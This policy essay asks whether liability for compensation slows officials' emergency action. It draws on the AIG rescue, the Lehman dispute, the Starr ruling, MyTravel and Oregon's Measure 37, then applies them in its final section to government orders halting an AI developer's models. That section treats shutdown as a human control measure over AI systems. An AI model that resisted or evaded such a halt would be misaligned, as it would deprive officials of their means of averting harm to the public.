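On 17 September 2008, the day after AIG's board accepted the rescue, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the New York Fed's outside law firm, wrote in an email that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and added, "But who's going to challenge them on this ground?" The U.S. Court of Federal Claims quoted the email in its 2015 ruling.

The email records an outside lawyer's impression of what officials knew, which is weaker evidence than an admission by the officials. But the New York Fed's general counsel shared the doubt, so officials put AIG's shares in a trust. They still made the loan and kept the equity.

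The AIG rescue is weak evidence that the risk of paying has no effect on officials in a crisis. The lawyer who saw the thin ice also doubted that anyone would sue, and officials who expect no lawsuit have no reason to fear an award. They could also argue, as the government later did at trial, that AIG's shareholders would have had nothing without the loan. And they expected AIG to collapse almost immediately if they waited.

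The case eventually forced officials to testify and the government to hand over confidential legal advice, including a New York Fed guide to its crisis powers known as the "Doomsday Book". Officials who remember this might check the law more carefully next time, or they might put fewer of their doubts in writing.

### Whether the law prevented a Lehman rescue

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the day before the AIG loan, and officials later said the law had stopped them from saving it. Bernanke said Lehman had too little collateral to meet Section 13(3)'s requirement of satisfactory security. In 2010, he told the official inquiry into the crisis that he could have saved the firm only by "breaking the law".

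Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He searched the records of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy and found no sign that they had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that legal obstacles had held them back.

Bernanke's explanation also changed. Eight days after Lehman failed, he told Congress that officials declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. He first mentioned the lack of collateral two weeks later, and has since said he regrets not being more straightforward at the start. The inquiry asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, and according to Ball he did not answer.

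Ball then calculated whether Lehman had enough collateral for a loan. He put its assets at about $570 billion, roughly equal to its debts, and $115 billion of those debts were not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded money at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged all $570 billion. Ball estimated that in practice it would have needed about $88 billion to operate for some weeks or months, and it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending programme would accept.

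Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, gave the officials' fullest reply. He argued that lending to Lehman during a run would have paid off the creditors who left first while its business collapsed. The Federal Reserve might have paid out $500 billion and been left holding damaged assets worth much less than Lehman claimed. Bankers who examined the firm's books that weekend thought it had overvalued $58 billion of property by close to half, though Geithner conceded that they may have had reason to exaggerate.

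Geithner considered AIG a better risk because its insurance businesses were valuable enough to support a loan. Ball argues that the Federal Reserve took more risk with AIG because the collateral included shares in private insurance companies whose value was highly uncertain.

Ball estimates Lehman's net worth at between minus $2 billion and $13 billion, while the most pessimistic study that Geithner cites puts it at minus $100 billion to minus $200 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* expresses doubt that Lehman was solvent or that officials had authority to lend to an insolvent firm. But in 2008, Section 13(3) did not explicitly require borrowers to be solvent, as both Ball and Geithner acknowledge.

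Much of Geithner's reply concerns whether a rescue would have worked. That overlaps with the legal question, because a loan to a doomed firm may be badly secured, but a rescue can be unwise without being illegal. Bernanke made both arguments at a 2018 event, according to Brookings' *Ten years after the financial crisis* (2018). Ball has strong evidence that officials had not worked out the legal position before they let Lehman fail, but nobody can now test whether the loan would have saved the firm.

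Ball thinks politics mattered more than law in the decision to let Lehman fail. He concludes that Paulson made that decision, although only the Federal Reserve had the power to lend, and that Paulson was reacting to public anger over earlier rescues. Paulson had said "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball also found that officials underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do.

Bernanke and Geithner blamed the failure to rescue Lehman on a limit on their powers, while Ball blames it mainly on officials' fear of criticism. Neither explanation involves a fear of having to pay compensation. CEPR's *If the Fed had Bailed Out Lehman, Who Would Have Stopped Them?* argues that nobody would have had standing to block a rescue in court. Any legal challenge would probably have resembled the AIG shareholders' suit, which came three years after the loan to AIG.

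### Reactions to the AIG ruling and the limits Congress imposed

Judge Wheeler ruled in 2015 that the government had taken AIG's equity illegally, and some observers expected the decision to restrict future rescues. Erik Gordon, a business professor, called it "a huge loss for the government" because it cast doubt on what officials could do in the next crisis (Carrier Management, 2015).

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Starr International Co. v. United States* similarly criticized the court for having "clipped the Federal Reserve's wings" without considering the consequences. The comment preferred a 1972 appeals court decision that interpreted nearly identical wording in another banking law as letting banks do whatever was "convenient or useful" in exercising their express powers. Under that reading, taking shares might have been a lawful part of making a risky loan.

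This worry is mostly about the terms the Federal Reserve could offer a failing firm, not about damages, since the judge awarded none. If officials could charge only interest, they might refuse a loan they would have made in return for shares.

Philip Wallach, a Brookings scholar (not Judge Evan Wallach, who sat on the AIG appeal), expected the risk of paying to have almost no effect on officials. In Brookings' *Why the AIG Trial Doesn't Matter*, written during the 2014 trial, he predicted that future officials would give "exactly zero weight" to the risk that a judge might criticise them years later, even if Starr won an enormous award. His main comparison was with Abraham Lincoln. In 1866 the Supreme Court condemned Lincoln's use of military law against civilians, but few people think less of him because of that ruling.

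After Judge Wheeler's decision, Wallach wrote in Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* that the Federal Reserve would worry more about the public and Congress. The Federal Reserve responded that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective", according to Naked Capitalism's *AIG Bailout Trial Judge Rebukes Fed for Overstepping Its Powers*. The Federal Circuit vacated the finding of illegality two years later, before any major financial crisis had tested Wallach's prediction.

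Wallach's argument about Congress was stronger, since Congress had already restricted Section 13(3) in 2010, a year before Starr sued. The Federal Reserve Board's *Extensions of Credit by Federal Reserve Banks* (2015) describes the new limits. The Federal Reserve may now lend under that section only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it could no longer lend to AIG alone. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance. The Federal Reserve may not lend to insolvent firms, and must have enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses.

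The officials who handled the 2008 crisis objected to losing these powers. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson all expressed concern about the country's ability to fight another crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Bernanke, Geithner, Paulson Voice Some Concern About Next Crisis* (2018). In his 2019 essay, Geithner listed the tools that Congress had removed or weakened and warned that new disclosure rules might discourage firms from borrowing. His assessment does not include shareholder lawsuits, which suggests that he did not see them as a leading obstacle.

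A legal requirement need not cause much delay if officials prepare for it. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening the Federal Reserve had announced a new emergency lending programme under Section 13(3), with the required approval of the Treasury Secretary.

### Liability and caution outside finance

European judges have limited compensation on the grounds that the risk of paying it could make officials too cautious. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British travel company Airtours from buying a competitor, First Choice. An EU court annulled that decision in 2002 because the Commission's economic analysis was badly flawed. Airtours, by then called MyTravel, claimed more than £500 million in damages.

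The court rejected the claim in *MyTravel v. Commission* on 9 September 2008, a week before the AIG rescue. It held that to get damages, a company had to show that the Commission had manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of its discretion. An ordinary error, even a fairly serious one, was not enough. The judges reasoned that if every mistake led to damages, the Commission might become too inhibited to do its job. They also considered how complex merger cases are and how little time officials have to decide them.

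This ruling made the Commission much less likely to have to pay damages, but courts could still annul its decisions. The judges left officials with reason to fear a finding of illegality but protected them from most of the financial consequences. They did not cite any measurements of how liability affects regulators. A company that had lost a valuable deal because of the Commission's mistakes had to bear the loss itself.

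Some relevant evidence comes from American land law. In 2004 Oregon voters approved Measure 37, which required state and local governments either to compensate certain owners for land-use rules that had reduced the value of their property or to waive the rules. Owners filed roughly 7,000 claims. *The Track Record on Takings Legislation* (Echeverria and Hansen-Young, 2008) reports that governments almost always waived the rules instead of paying. Voters narrowed the law in 2007.

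Oregon's experience suggests that a duty to pay can strongly affect officials' decisions if their agency has to find the money. But Oregon's law supplied no money for compensation and let governments waive the rules instead of paying. It also exempted rules that protected public health and safety, so it is weak evidence of how officials would behave in an emergency.

A study of military hospitals found that liability can affect public employees even when they do not pay damages themselves. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber compared American service members, who could not sue over negligent treatment in these hospitals, with their relatives, who could. They also examined what happened when base hospitals closed. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

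The government would have paid any damages, so the doctors were probably worried about their reputations or the disruption of a lawsuit. They responded by providing more care. Officials worried about AI might similarly ask for another test before acting, or halt a model just in case. Their choice would depend on whether they expected more trouble over a needless halt or a missed danger.

### From lending money to stopping a model

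Officials who halted an AI developer would have much the same protection from personal liability as those who rescued AIG. The AI Kill Switch Act does not address immunity, so the general rules would apply, and the Judgment Fund would normally pay any award. The AIG case suggests that officials will accept some legal risk if they believe disaster is imminent. German officials did the same when they shut nuclear reactors after Fukushima.

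Officials in 2008 had less reason to fear having to pay compensation than officials halting an AI developer would, because they were rescuing a failing firm rather than stopping a healthy one. AIG's board had also accepted the terms, whereas a halted developer could ask for an injunction within days. A judge might then lift the order while the danger remained, so officials would have good reason to check their legal authority before acting.

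The danger from an AI model would also be harder to judge. Officials knew in September 2008 that AIG was about to run out of cash, but they were not as certain about the danger from Fable 5 in June 2026. Officials will probably ignore the cost of preventing a catastrophe if they are almost certain it will happen, but they may not if they think the risk is small or doubtful.

Fear of blame could make officials quicker or slower to shut down an AI model. If they left it running and it caused a disaster, people would ask why they had ignored the warnings. If they switched it off and nothing happened, hospitals and businesses that depended on it would complain, and officials could rarely prove that they had prevented anything. Public opinion about AI might therefore influence them more than the prospect of paying compensation.

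The June order gives only limited evidence about delay. The Commerce Department used an untested interpretation of export law against a company that could afford years of litigation, so the risk of a lawsuit clearly did not stop it. But David Sacks says the order came after Anthropic refused a request, and officials have not said publicly whether legal or financial worries affected how long they waited.

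The potential bill is still small when officials must act within minutes. At the $93 billion annual rate that FutureSearch forecast, Anthropic would take in about $11 million an hour. If officials halted all its models for six hours while they checked a warning, the company would lose at most about $64 million in sales. That is a lot of money, but it would be unlikely to persuade an official who seriously feared a catastrophe to let the models run.

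Confusion over who may give the order could delay officials much longer than the risk of paying. An official who needs a lawyer's opinion at night may lose an hour, even with generous immunity. Congress could reduce that delay by specifying in advance who decides and on what grounds. Agencies could also rehearse the procedure, as they do for other emergencies.

The bill matters much more if the halt continues. At the same rate, a year without sales would cost Anthropic $93 billion in revenue, more than the Judgment Fund paid out in the 18 years to 2025. Anthropic's loss would be smaller because it would save some costs, and a court might award only part of that loss. Even so, politicians would probably press officials to end the halt. This pressure could shorten an unnecessary halt, but it could also lead the agency to release a dangerous model before anyone had repaired it.

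Charging the agency for part of the award would increase that pressure, and the agency might give up a costly halt, as Oregon's governments gave up their land-use rules. Congress could limit the risk by having the Judgment Fund pay the compensation for the first few days of every halt. Officials could then act quickly on a warning and would face the cost only when they decided whether to continue.
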